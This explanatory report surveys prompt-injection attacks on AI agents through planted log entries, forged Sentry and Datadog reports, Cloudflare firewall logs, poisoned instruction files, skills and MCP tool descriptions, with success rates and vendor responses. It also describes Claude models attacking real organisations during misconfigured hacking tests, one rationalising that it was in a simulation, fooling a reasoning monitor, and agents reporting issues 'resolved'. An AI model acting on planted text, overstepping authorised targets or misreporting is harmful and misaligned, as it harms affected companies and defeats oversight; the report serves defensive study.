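Shah wrote all the attacks by hand and personally labelled each one obvious or disguised. The program that identified dangerous commands used text patterns that Shah had not validated, so it may have flagged some harmless commands and missed some harmful ones. This affects the influence rate more than the hijack rate, because the hijack rate is measured by matching planted commands word for word, which requires less judgement.

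The agents were not commercial products. They could issue any command, and the test records were all they read. In a real company, the attack might have to overcome read-only access or a large volume of ordinary telemetry.

The margins of error are also too narrow. For Sonnet's 0%, Shah gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 2.3%, which treats the 160 trials as independent. But the trials were 32 attacks repeated five times each, and GPT-4o's results show that a model can respond to one attack the same way every time. If the repeats added no information, the upper limit for 32 attacks would be about 11%. The true limit lies between these figures. The differences between the top and bottom of the table would still hold with wider margins, but the ranking of models with similar scores might not.

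### Fake errors in Sentry

Tenet published its first attack, which it named Agentjacking, in June 2026. Its post, *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), describes an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from applications and shows them to developers.

When a web page fails in a visitor's browser, the page can send Sentry a report with a key that identifies the website. The browser needs this key, so it is in the website's public code, where anyone can copy it. The key only lets its holder send reports, not read them, and Sentry's documentation describes it as safe to publish.

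The attacker copies the key and sends Sentry a fake error report. Muncaster (2026) explains in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that the attacker formats part of the message to look like Sentry's advice on resolving the error. Later, a developer asks a coding agent to fix the website's unresolved errors. The agent fetches them through MCP, finds the fake report and runs the recommended command, which installs the attacker's software. This software has all the developer's permissions and can reach any cloud keys and code-repository passwords on the machine.

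Unlike in AIOpsDoom, the whole record is a forgery, and the attacker never has to send the company's own servers a suspicious request.

Tenet reported an 85% success rate across popular coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It also found 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept a forged report. Neither Muncaster nor The Next Web's *Agentjacking* gives the number of attempts behind the 85%, so that figure is hard to compare with LogJack's rates.

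Some of the attacks apparently reached real companies. Tenet's post mentions more than 100 agents that acted on its fake errors in "controlled testing", and confirmed cases at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. If so, this is stronger evidence than a laboratory test, because the companies chose the agents and permissions themselves.

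A usable key lets an attacker get a false report into an organisation's Sentry account, but the organisation's developers may not have an agent that reads Sentry. The confirmed cases come to about 4% of the 2,388, although Tenet may not have tried them all.

According to Tenet, agents ran the code even when they had been told to ignore untrusted data. One sentence stopped most attacks in LogJack, but it told agents not to carry out any fixes, an instruction they can follow without knowing where a fix came from. An agent told to ignore untrusted data must first work out which data is untrusted, and the attacker has designed the report to look like advice from Sentry.

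### How a blocked request reaches the agent

Tenet presented a broader set of attacks, called Ghostjacking, at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas on 9 August 2026. The most surprising one uses the web application firewall of Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for many sites. The firewall inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look malicious.

SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes an attacker who sends a request that the firewall is sure to block. The request's User-Agent header normally names the visitor's browser, but the sender can write anything there. The attacker fills it with text that looks like a security scanner's report of a problem with the company's domain settings.

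The firewall works as intended and blocks the request before it reaches the website. It also records what it blocked, including the User-Agent header, because security staff need to see what attackers are trying to do. This puts the attacker's text in the company's security log.

An analyst then asks an agent to review the blocked requests. The agent reads the supposed finding and changes the domain settings, which browsers and mail servers use to find the company. The new settings send the company's web and email traffic to the attacker. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent then reports that it has resolved the issue.

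A log of blocked requests is unusually risky for such an agent to read. Most of an application's log comes from ordinary visitors, but the firewall blocked these requests because they looked hostile, so the more accurate the firewall is, the more of this log consists of text from attackers.

The attack also requires the agent to have write access to the domain settings. In one demonstration, the coding agent Cursor had one MCP connection for reading Cloudflare's records and another for making changes. The attack succeeded with Claude Code in nine of ten attempts on a set-up that Coker (2026) describes in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall* as Cloudflare's own recommendation.

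The attack on Datadog, a monitoring service, is closer to Agentjacking. Websites that use Datadog publish a key for sending it data from visitors' browsers, and Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys. Tenet used such a key to create a false urgent alert. Claude Code responded by running a command that gave Tenet passwords and cloud credentials from the test machine.

Tenet also returned to Sentry and got the company's AI assistant, Seer, to pass a false fix to a coding agent as Seer's own conclusion.

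### From 0% to 90% with the same model

The Claude Code agent in the Cloudflare tests ran on Sonnet 4.6, the model that never obeyed a planted command in LogJack. Several differences between the studies could help explain this.

LogJack counted a success only when the agent copied a command word for word, while Tenet counted one whenever the agent made the right change to the domain settings, by any method. Tenet's measure is therefore closer to LogJack's influence rate, which was 19.4% for Sonnet, still far from Tenet's result.

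Tenet may also have used better attacks. Shah wrote one set of texts for all eight models. Tenet told SecurityWeek that it had used one AI session to devise an attack on another, learning from each refusal what wording the target would accept. If Tenet refined its Cloudflare text this way, its rate shows how the model responds to a persistent attacker who can test attacks on a copy first. Anyone can use Claude Code, so a real attacker could do the same.

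The tasks differed too. An agent that an analyst has asked to review security events may treat a finding about domain settings as a normal thing to fix. LogJack covered many kinds of records and repairs, and it included some crude attacks that lower the average.

Ten attempts is also a very small sample. If the attempts were independent, nine successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 56% to almost 100%. Even 56% is far above LogJack's result, so a score of 0% on one benchmark is not good evidence that a model is safe to connect to a company's logs.

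### How many companies are exposed?

Tenet has a commercial reason to make the danger look large. SecurityWeek describes it as a startup that emerged in June 2026 to protect organisations from rogue agents. Tenet's researchers concluded that the real fix is to watch what an agent is about to do and stop it, and Tenet sells that kind of product. It has also released a free tool, agent-jackstop, that restricts what Claude Code and Cursor can do.

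Shah found that agents act on text planted in logs, and so did Pasquini and colleagues in separate work, so the evidence for the basic mechanism does not come only from Tenet. Tenet's estimates of how many companies are at risk have much less support.

Coker's article opens with Tenet's finding that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. The closest figures in the article are that 42% of these companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. Antipov (2026), in *Межсетевой экран заблокировал атаку — а потом сам её и провёл*, notes that those shares come from the two vendors. The "half" therefore appears to be based on how many companies use the products. To be vulnerable, a company must also have connected an agent to the product and let the agent change settings or run commands without effective human approval.

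Tenet's count of actual set-ups is far smaller. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations using a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies (1.2% of the list). The true number is probably higher, because some companies will have such a set-up without mentioning it publicly.

Tenet extrapolated another figure, of more than 15,000 organisations, from 73 public items about 48 companies, according to Antipov. Companies that publish details of their AI tools are probably keener on them than most, which would make the estimate too high. Antipov also reports that 2,700 organisations show signs of the vulnerable Cloudflare set-up, but SC Media and Coker both give a figure of that size for the exposed Datadog keys.

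### How the vendors responded

Tenet reported the first attack to Sentry on 3 June 2026. According to Tenet, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter that blocks one specific piece of text, so an attacker can get past it by using different text. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, adds that Sentry pointed to protective software run by the model providers.

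Sentry's position is partly reasonable. It has to accept error reports from strangers' browsers, because many of the errors happen there, and it can't reliably tell an invented crash from a real one. But the forgery depended on text in a report looking like Sentry's own advice, and Sentry could make that harder because it controls how it presents reports to agents.

In June, Tenet also told Datadog and Cloudflare about the later attacks. Neither company appears to have responded publicly. Tenet told SC Media that everything fixable had been fixed before the talk, and that the platforms acknowledge they cannot close the remaining gap at their end. The companies might describe their view differently.

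Cloudflare has since made it easier to connect agents to logs. On 30 September, Cloudflare's *Detect and send production issues straight to your agent* (2026) announced a feature that groups an application's failures and sends the errors, logs and traces to a coding agent. The agent can investigate and open a pull request, which is a proposed code change that somebody can review before accepting it. The review could catch a harmful change to the company's code, but it would not catch a harmful command that the agent ran while investigating.

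Shah reported Model Armor's failure through Google's programme for rewarding people who find security flaws. Google replied that such bypasses are "not in scope, regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". This means the programme does not cover them, but Google may still be working on the problem elsewhere. Shah also reported the Prompt Shield results to Microsoft, but does not mention a reply.

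Tenet also found a separate flaw in Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, which Anthropic confirmed and fixed. The flaw allowed text planted in a document to be used to get data past a restriction on network access. Anthropic could fix this with a software update because the restriction was ordinary code, but that kind of update cannot teach a model to tell a real repair from a false one.

### What is known about newer models

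Nobody appears to have published a test of planted log entries on the strongest current models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Their developers do test for prompt injection in general. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Fable 5.2 has a section on injection in agentic systems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes that section in a review.

An agent's resistance to attacks in one setting is a poor guide to its resistance in another. According to system card figures reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards. In LogJack, the same model ran the planted command in 8.8% of trials.

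The system card also reports that by the 200th attempt through the graphical interface, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would have been enough for an 86% chance of at least one success. The lower figure after 200 attempts suggests that some attacks succeed quickly while others almost never work, even when repeated. The success rate for a single attempt therefore understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying.

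TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, an earlier model than GPT-6.2 Astra, attacks in the chat itself rarely succeeded, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Agents read logs through tools, so commands planted in logs could succeed more often than a low overall rate suggests.

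### Attacks outside the laboratory

There is no confirmed public case of a criminal using a planted log entry to control an agent. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* states that all the reported Ghostjacking attacks were controlled laboratory tests. Agentjacking went beyond the laboratory if Tenet's code ran at real companies, but that code was a test by researchers.

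Attackers have also planted instructions outside logs. *When an AI agent came knocking* (sysdesign-wiki, 2026), a summary of Datadog's own report, describes an outsider's attack on the company's public code repository on 27 February 2026. The attacker, apparently an autonomous AI agent, opened two issues (public tickets for reporting software problems). An automated process used Claude to sort new issues, and the planted text told Claude to relabel every issue, give the attacker a say over code changes and send a story to the company's chat system. Claude identified the text as malicious, refused and sorted the issues as usual.

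This real attack exploited the same weakness as a planted log entry, since anyone can open an issue and an agent will read it. But the issue's text was an open attempt to make the model abandon its task, much like the crude commands that agents resist in tests. Claude's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how it would have handled a command that looked like a plausible repair.

Shah cites another real case, in which an attacker modified Amazon's Q Developer coding assistant to include instructions to delete cloud resources. The instructions were in the software itself, so the attacker needed more access than someone who only sends bad requests to a website.

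The lack of known cases is weak evidence that log attacks are not happening. Most security software treats a misled agent's actions as authorised, and a company might blame the damage on an ordinary mistake by the agent. An investigator who suspected an attack could still search the log for the attacker's text, which stays there until somebody deletes it or the company's retention period ends.

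## What happens when configuration or instruction files are altered?

Altering a configuration file is more likely to work for an attacker than planting text in a log, because programs routinely load their configuration and do what it specifies, while an agent may not read the log or act on it. Somebody can change how the web shop's security program behaves, without touching its code, by editing the limit on failed logins. If the limit is set to one, the program locks out every customer who makes a single typing mistake. If it is set to a million, the program no longer protects any account.

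Companies often review changes to configuration files less carefully than changes to code, partly because a new setting looks minor and partly because some settings have to take effect within minutes. They also tend to send the same file to every machine that runs the program, so a mistake reaches all of them at about the same time. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers faulty data for recognising attacks. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million computers, even though it did not replace the program that used the data.

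### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare (2025) describes a similar accident in its own network. The company scores requests that pass through the network to help websites block bots (automated visitors). A machine-learning model calculates each score from about 60 traits of the request, called features, and a configuration file lists the features to use. A database query generates this file every five minutes. Cloudflare sends each new version to its whole network so that it can respond quickly when bots change their behaviour.

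At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see details of some underlying tables. The query that built the file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database. After the change, it also found the same columns in a second database and returned duplicates. These pushed the file past 200 features, the most that Cloudflare's traffic software had reserved memory for, and the newer version of that software crashed.

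Those numbers are not quite consistent. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives 120, well below the limit. To exceed the limit, the list must have more than tripled, and Cloudflare does not explain how in its post-mortem.

Customers' websites began returning errors at 11:28. The network then repeatedly recovered and failed because engineers were applying the permission change gradually, so the query produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database it ran on. Internal faults rarely come and go like this, so the team suspected an attack. The suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, coincidentally went down too. The team stopped sending out new files at 14:24 and then restored an old one. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. The monitoring company ThousandEyes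 lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected.

The older version of the traffic software did not crash, but it gave every request a score of zero, which marks a visitor as a bot. Websites with rules against bots therefore blocked people. The rules worked correctly on false data. This kind of failure is harder to notice than a crash because the software reports no error.

Cloudflare's own system generated the file and delivered it by the normal route, and nobody tampered with it. A digital signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since, so it would have confirmed this file as genuine. A size check or a trial on a few machines would have had a better chance of stopping it. Cloudflare said afterwards that it would check configuration files from its own systems as strictly as it checks input from users.

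### Files that instruct agents

Coding agents start each session with no memory of the last one, so developers keep standing instructions, such as how to run a project's tests, in a text file that the agent loads when it starts. Claude Code uses a file named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and several other agents also use AGENTS.md. Some products call these instructions "rules".

A skill is an instruction file for one kind of task, such as editing presentations, and often comes with scripts for the agent to run. Users can write skills themselves or download them. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a marketplace with more than 631,000 skills and no mandatory security review.

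Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, describe what a coding agent sends to its model at the start of a task. In plain words, it is:

first input = system prompt + skills and rules + user's request

The system prompt is standing text written by the developer. According to Anthropic, Claude Code delivers the contents of CLAUDE.md as a user message directly after the system prompt. Choi and colleagues label instructions I and text from strangers U. Text planted in an instruction file starts in I, while text planted in a log starts in U and succeeds only if the model treats it as part of I.

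A poisoned instruction file affects every new session until somebody removes the text, whereas a planted log entry affects only the investigations that read it. Restarting the agent does not help, because it loads the file again. Anthropic advises developers to share CLAUDE.md with their team through the project's repository, which would also distribute a poisoned version. Claude Code also loads notes that Claude wrote in earlier sessions, so a false note can persist too.

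Unlike the autoscaler's settings, these files guide the agent without strictly controlling it. Anthropic describes them as context, not enforced configuration, and tells developers who must be certain an action is blocked to use a hook, a small program that runs before the agent uses a tool. A model can therefore disregard a line in these files, whether an attacker planted it or a developer wrote it as a safeguard.

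Zhu and colleagues tested whether adding security rules to an agent's instructions protects against malicious code. They hid such code in 20 real software projects and had the agent Codex, running on GPT-5.4, do ordinary jobs in them across 1,920 runs. The code stole a secret in 45.5% of runs when the job was to run the project's tests, and in 8.6% when the job was to fix a bug. The security rules led to more warnings but no clear fall in thefts, often because the agent gave the warning after the code had run.

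### Tool descriptions that change after approval

An agent that connects to an MCP server receives a description of each tool the server offers. The model reads the full description, while the user often sees only a short version. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrates how an attacker can exploit this gap. The company built a tool that appeared to add two numbers but had instructions hidden in its description. The coding agent Cursor followed them, read the user's private keys and passed them to the tool as an extra input. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its approval window did not show the whole input.

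In a second demonstration, the description of the attacker's adding tool contained instructions for using a different, trusted email tool. The agent then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient, and the adding tool did not have to run for this to happen.

A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it, so that the agent receives the new text instead of the approved one. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull and recommends storing a hash of the description (a short fingerprint calculated from the text) and checking it before each use. This would detect a later change, but it would not help a user who had approved a malicious description in the first place. The demonstrations, which date from April 2025, show that the attack can work but include no success rates.

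### Getting text into the file

An attacker who cannot edit an agent's files may be able to get the agent to edit them. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant, and similar agents. These agents can edit several of their own files. AGENTS.md holds general instructions, SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and limits, USER.md describes the user, and MEMORY.md holds long-term notes.

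Li and colleagues divided the attack into two stages and tested them separately. In the first, an agent with clean files comes across the attacker's text in a web page, email or document during an ordinary task. The attack succeeds if the agent copies the text into one of its files or installs a malicious skill. In the second, the text is already in place, and the attack succeeds if the agent does the harm during a later task. Each stage has 30 cases for each of the four files and 30 for skills. The table gives averages across the models tested.

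| Agent | Poisoned its own files | Acted on poisoned files | Completed the user's task (first stage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 65.7% | 69.2% | 78.5% |
| Nanobot | 64.2% | 73.5% | 80.2% |
| NemoClaw | 56.2% | 50.9% | 74.0% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4 only) | 65.0% | 65.0% | 61.7% |
| ZeroClaw | 26.3% | 35.8% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5 only) | 26.7% | 21.7% | 56.7% |
| SeClaw | 13.0% | 10.5% | 52.8% |

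SeClaw, designed for security, resisted best but completed only about half of its legitimate tasks. The percentages for Codex and Claude Code are consistent with 60 cases per stage rather than the full 150, so those two can be compared only roughly with the other agents.

SOUL.md was the easiest file to poison, with an average success rate of 42.7% across five agents and three models. Li and colleagues suggest that agents treat it as less sensitive. Skills were the hardest to plant, because the agent has to find a package, perhaps download it, and install it in the right place. Once the poisoned text was in place, agents followed AGENTS.md most often, in 50.9% of cases on average and 85.6% on Nanobot. A developer who can protect only one file should therefore probably choose AGENTS.md, even though SOUL.md is easier to poison.

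All of these rates are higher than a random sample of attacks would produce, because the benchmark includes only attacks that had already worked once. Li and colleagues had a language model write the cases, then tried them against OpenClaw running on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only 20.1% of the first-stage cases and 46.1% of the second-stage cases succeeded. The benchmark is still useful for comparing agents.

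### What agents do with a poisoned skill

Qu and colleagues assumed that the user had already installed a malicious skill. They put the malicious code in the skill's worked examples and sample settings, where a programmer would expect to find code, rather than writing orders to the agent. An agent that follows the skill copies the example and runs it.

The team used a language model to expand 81 handwritten skills into 1,070 and tested each on eight agent-model combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code ran the malicious code in 25 cases (2.3%) and wrote it out without running it in another 119. When the team replaced the examples with direct instructions to do the same harm, the same combination followed none of them. Pasquini and colleagues had found a similar contrast with logs, where agents ignored crude commands but accepted a false diagnosis.

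The program around the model made a large difference. Claude Code adds security checks, while the agent OpenHands relies on the model's own training for protection. Sonnet's rate rose from 2.3% in Claude Code to 10.7% in OpenHands, and the rate for the Chinese model GLM-4.7 rose from 2.4% to 27.1%.

Some of the other rates are too low because the team counted runs that ended in a technical failure as failed attacks. Codex with GPT-5.4 ran the malicious code in 3.8% of all runs, but 61% of its runs ended in a technical failure. Among the 417 that finished, the rate was 9.8%. Excluding technical failures raises the rate for the model MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands from 25.5% to 72%.

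Only one of the 1,070 skills worked on all three models the team tested in Claude Code. It was a nine-line script that altered a configuration file, adding the attacker's server to the places where Python's package installer looks for software. The script looks like routine set-up and steals nothing itself. The damage comes later, when the user installs a package supplied by the attacker.

*Poisoned Skills* (Manjusha and Emani, 2026) measured how often a poisoned instruction file makes a model answer questions it would normally refuse. The researchers gave 270 such questions, on subjects including malware and physical harm, to seven models with publicly available weights. With a harmless instruction file, the models answered 0.5% of the questions. With a file containing a jailbreak (text designed to override a model's safety training), they answered 45% on average, ranging from 13.7% for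 GLM-5.3-flash to 68.9% for a version of Google's Gemma 4.

The contrast with the harmless file shows that the jailbreak caused the answers. Manjusha and Emani did not try the same jailbreak as an ordinary user message, so the comparison doesn't show how much placing it in a file mattered. The file also supplied the agent's whole system prompt, which gave it more authority than a skill normally has among a developer's other instructions.

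### Harmful configurations without an attacker

A user can also make an agent dangerous by accident. In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) searched for ordinary-looking configurations that lead to harmful actions. They took 473 of the most popular skills from ClawHub, a public collection for OpenClaw, and had a model list harmful things an agent could do with each one. This gave 1,590 target actions, such as raising a speaker's volume to an unsafe level.

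For each target, the search starts with a newly installed agent. A language model proposes realistic changes to the agent's files that don't order the target action or use manipulative tricks. The agent then works on a task with simulated tools, and another model judges how close it came to the target. The search builds on the most promising attempts and stops at the first success or after 125 configurations.

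The search reached 39.2% of the targets, and 75.1% of the skills had at least one configuration that led to harm. A separate judge rated 91.8% of the successful configurations benign, meaning they contained neither a direct order nor an attack. In one example, the search gave an agent connected to the chat service Slack a principle of "digital hygiene", which made deleting things part of its job and discouraged it from asking first. The search also added a regular clean-up to the agent's schedule, and the agent deleted messages in bulk. A user could write both texts in good faith, but an instruction not to ask for confirmation is a warning sign that the judge's definition of "benign" doesn't cover.

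Changing one file was enough to cause harm for only 8.3% of the targets, and most successful configurations changed two or three. A reviewer who approves each file separately could therefore miss the problem. About two thirds of the successful configurations changed the list of tasks that the agent performs on a schedule. When the agent was working from that list, it seldom contacted the user before acting.

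Nöther and colleagues conclude that a misconfigured agent is a substantially greater risk than one under attack. On a subset of 100 skills, their search reached 38.2% of the targets, while instructions planted in a tool's output reached 7.8%. But the search was designed to find harm and could revise its configuration after every failure, which users do not do. The result shows that harmful configurations exist for many skills, but not how often people write them.

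### Why these rates cannot be ranked

The four main studies use the term "attack success rate" or something close to it, but they count different things.

| Study | What counts as a success | What affects the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The agent saves the attacker's text, or acts on text already saved | The cases had already worked on one agent |
| Qu and colleagues | The agent runs the malicious code | The skill is already installed, and technical failures count as safe |
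| Manjusha and Emani | The model answers a forbidden question | The poisoned file is the whole system prompt, and the agent has no tools |
| Nöther and colleagues | The agent performs a harmful action with simulated tools | The search can try 125 configurations, and there is no attacker |

The studies also tested different models. Nöther and colleagues ran their main test on Gemma 4 31B, which is much weaker than the best current models, so we can't infer much about which danger is greater from the gap between their 39.2% and Sonnet's 2.3%. It is safer to compare results within a study, such as GLM-4.7's results in Claude Code and in OpenHands.

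None of these rates measures the probability that a company will suffer harm. To estimate that, a researcher would also need to know how often attackers succeed in placing a poisoned file where an agent can load it, and how often the agent loads it for a relevant task. Li and colleagues tested part of the first step in the laboratory.

### The wiping instructions in Amazon Q

In July 2025, a hacker inserted destructive instructions into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The instructions were to return the user's computer to a near-factory state, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*.

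The attack began with a configuration error. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, the system that builds the assistant held an access token with inappropriate permissions. The hacker used the token to add malicious code to the assistant's public repository. Amazon's release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0, which Amazon then distributed to users.

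AWS found that the code failed to run because of a syntax error. The hacker said the wiper was "designed to be defective" as a warning, SC Media reports. Both may be true if the error was deliberate. Either way, the defect protected users after Amazon's own checks had failed to. TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* adds that Amazon acknowledged the problem almost a week after the compromised code became available, and released a clean version the next day. The incident shows that an attacker can reach an agent's users through an official update. Because the code never ran, the incident does not show that the agent would have obeyed it.

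A project's own files can carry an attack too. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a later flaw in software that supports Amazon Q. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in its configuration files could run automatically. The flaw did not depend on misleading a model, and AWS could fix it with an update.

### When the agent's own instructions are false

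The most serious known case of a false instruction involved no attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the environment. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

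In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, taking passwords and gaining access to several hundred rows of customer or business data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the credentials it collected there to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

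The exercise asked the models to attack whatever they could reach, which would have harmed nobody if the prompt had been true. By that test, the prompt contained a false fact. Anthropic takes this view in its July report, describing the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to behave as their developers intend.

In September, Anthropic revised that view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now attributes the behaviour both to the false prompt and to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way lets them continue, and recklessness, which means being willing to cause harm to finish the task.

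The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. Anthropic's researchers restarted the run from various points and edited what the model saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed individual tool results to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the run, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

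The false prompt explains more of what Opus 4.7 did. It recognised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and the prompt did not specify which systems were off limits. When the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A correct prompt might therefore have prevented its attacks. With Mythos 5, developers also need to change how the model responds when evidence contradicts its instructions.

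In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

The false belief also misled monitoring software that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or recklessness. The software missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Monitors that block actions while the model is working reliably caught the same kinds of behaviour.

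## What happens when an API or data feed returns false values?

Most API responses contain only values, such as a price or a stock level. A wrong value includes no command for a guardrail to find, unlike a poisoned tool description or the false prompt in Anthropic's hacking exercises.

### A valid response with the wrong number

Developers commonly check an API response in two ways, neither of which tests whether its values match the real world. Authentication confirms which service sent the response. A schema check confirms that it has the expected fields and the right type of data in each, such as a whole number for a quantity.

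Suppose a purchasing agent looks after a product that sells about 100 units a day. When stock falls below 500 units, the agent orders enough to bring the total up to 2,500. The warehouse holds 2,000 units, but the stock API reports 20, because since its last update it has counted cases of 100 instead of single units. The agent calculates:

order = 2,500 − 20 = 2,480 units

After the delivery, the warehouse holds 4,480 units, or about 45 days of sales. At £15 a unit, the company has spent £37,200 on stock it did not yet need. The agent may also have paid for express delivery, since the reported 20 units would last only a few hours. If nobody notices the error, the API will return the new total as about 45, and the agent will order roughly 2,455 more.

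The order would have been right if the record had been true. The response came from the real stock system and had a whole number in the quantity field, so it passed both checks. Rejecting low numbers would not help, because the agent's job is to respond to low stock. The opposite error is harder to spot. If the API reported 2,000 units when only 20 were left, the agent would not reorder, and the product would sell out the same day.

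Public APIs often return a success code and a wrong result when a request contains a small mistake. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 research APIs with plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name. Eleven of them failed this way on at least one request. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection, which was up to 691 times too large. Three dropped a filter because its value contained a typo.

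A response can also mislead by leaving something out. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a research agent whose search tool never returned more than 20 documents. For one search, the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched, and the agent reviewed those 20 and moved on.

### Mango Markets and the price oracle

A price oracle is a feed that supplies market prices to a program. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and can hold and move money, rely on oracles because they cannot look up outside prices themselves. Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency exchange run by smart contracts, let users borrow against the value of their accounts, which it calculated from oracle prices.

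In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to take both sides of a large bet on the price of MNGO, Mango's own token. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges, which pushed up its price. The oracle passed the higher price to Mango, and the account that had bet on a rise showed a large profit. Eisenberg borrowed about $110 million against it and withdrew the money.

In round numbers, if the bet covers 400 million tokens at 4 cents each and the price rises to 40 cents, the winning account gains 400 million × $0.36 = $144 million on paper. The losing account owes the same amount. The scheme still paid because the owner could abandon the losing account, and because pushing up the price of a token that few people trade can cost far less than $144 million.

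The oracle accurately reported a price at which people were really trading. The price misled Mango because the exchange treated it as a measure of the account's value as collateral for a loan.

A New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, according to Blockworks' *Crypto trader convicted in $110M Mango Markets fraud trial*. His lawyers had argued that Mango's software allowed the trades. On 23 May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian vacated both commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

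Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors had not shown a sufficient link between the crimes and the New York district where they brought the case. They had pointed to an investor in Poughkeepsie who could not withdraw MNGO because of the false price, but the judge ruled that this was not an essential part of Eisenberg's conduct. He also found that the evidence on the wire fraud charge did not show a false representation to Mango.

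The ruling does not make it legal to manipulate an oracle. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged the trades on other platforms by their effect on the wider market, not by what Mango's software allowed. But fraud law requires a lie, and a trader can mislead a program without making a false statement to anyone. Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

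### The false tweet of April 2013

At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's (AP) Twitter account falsely reported that there had been two explosions at the White House and that Barack Obama was injured. KQED reports that the main US share indexes lost 1% within minutes, and that Reuters put the S&P 500's loss in value at $136.5 billion. The AP and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered almost as fast as they had fallen.

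The speed of the fall suggests that computers were involved. *Fake Tweet Causes Financial Markets To Drop* (Zarroli, 2013) reports that one trader, Joe Saluzzi, thought high-speed trading programs were almost certainly responsible. But this was an opinion given the next day, not the result of an investigation, and it does not establish what the programs were reacting to.

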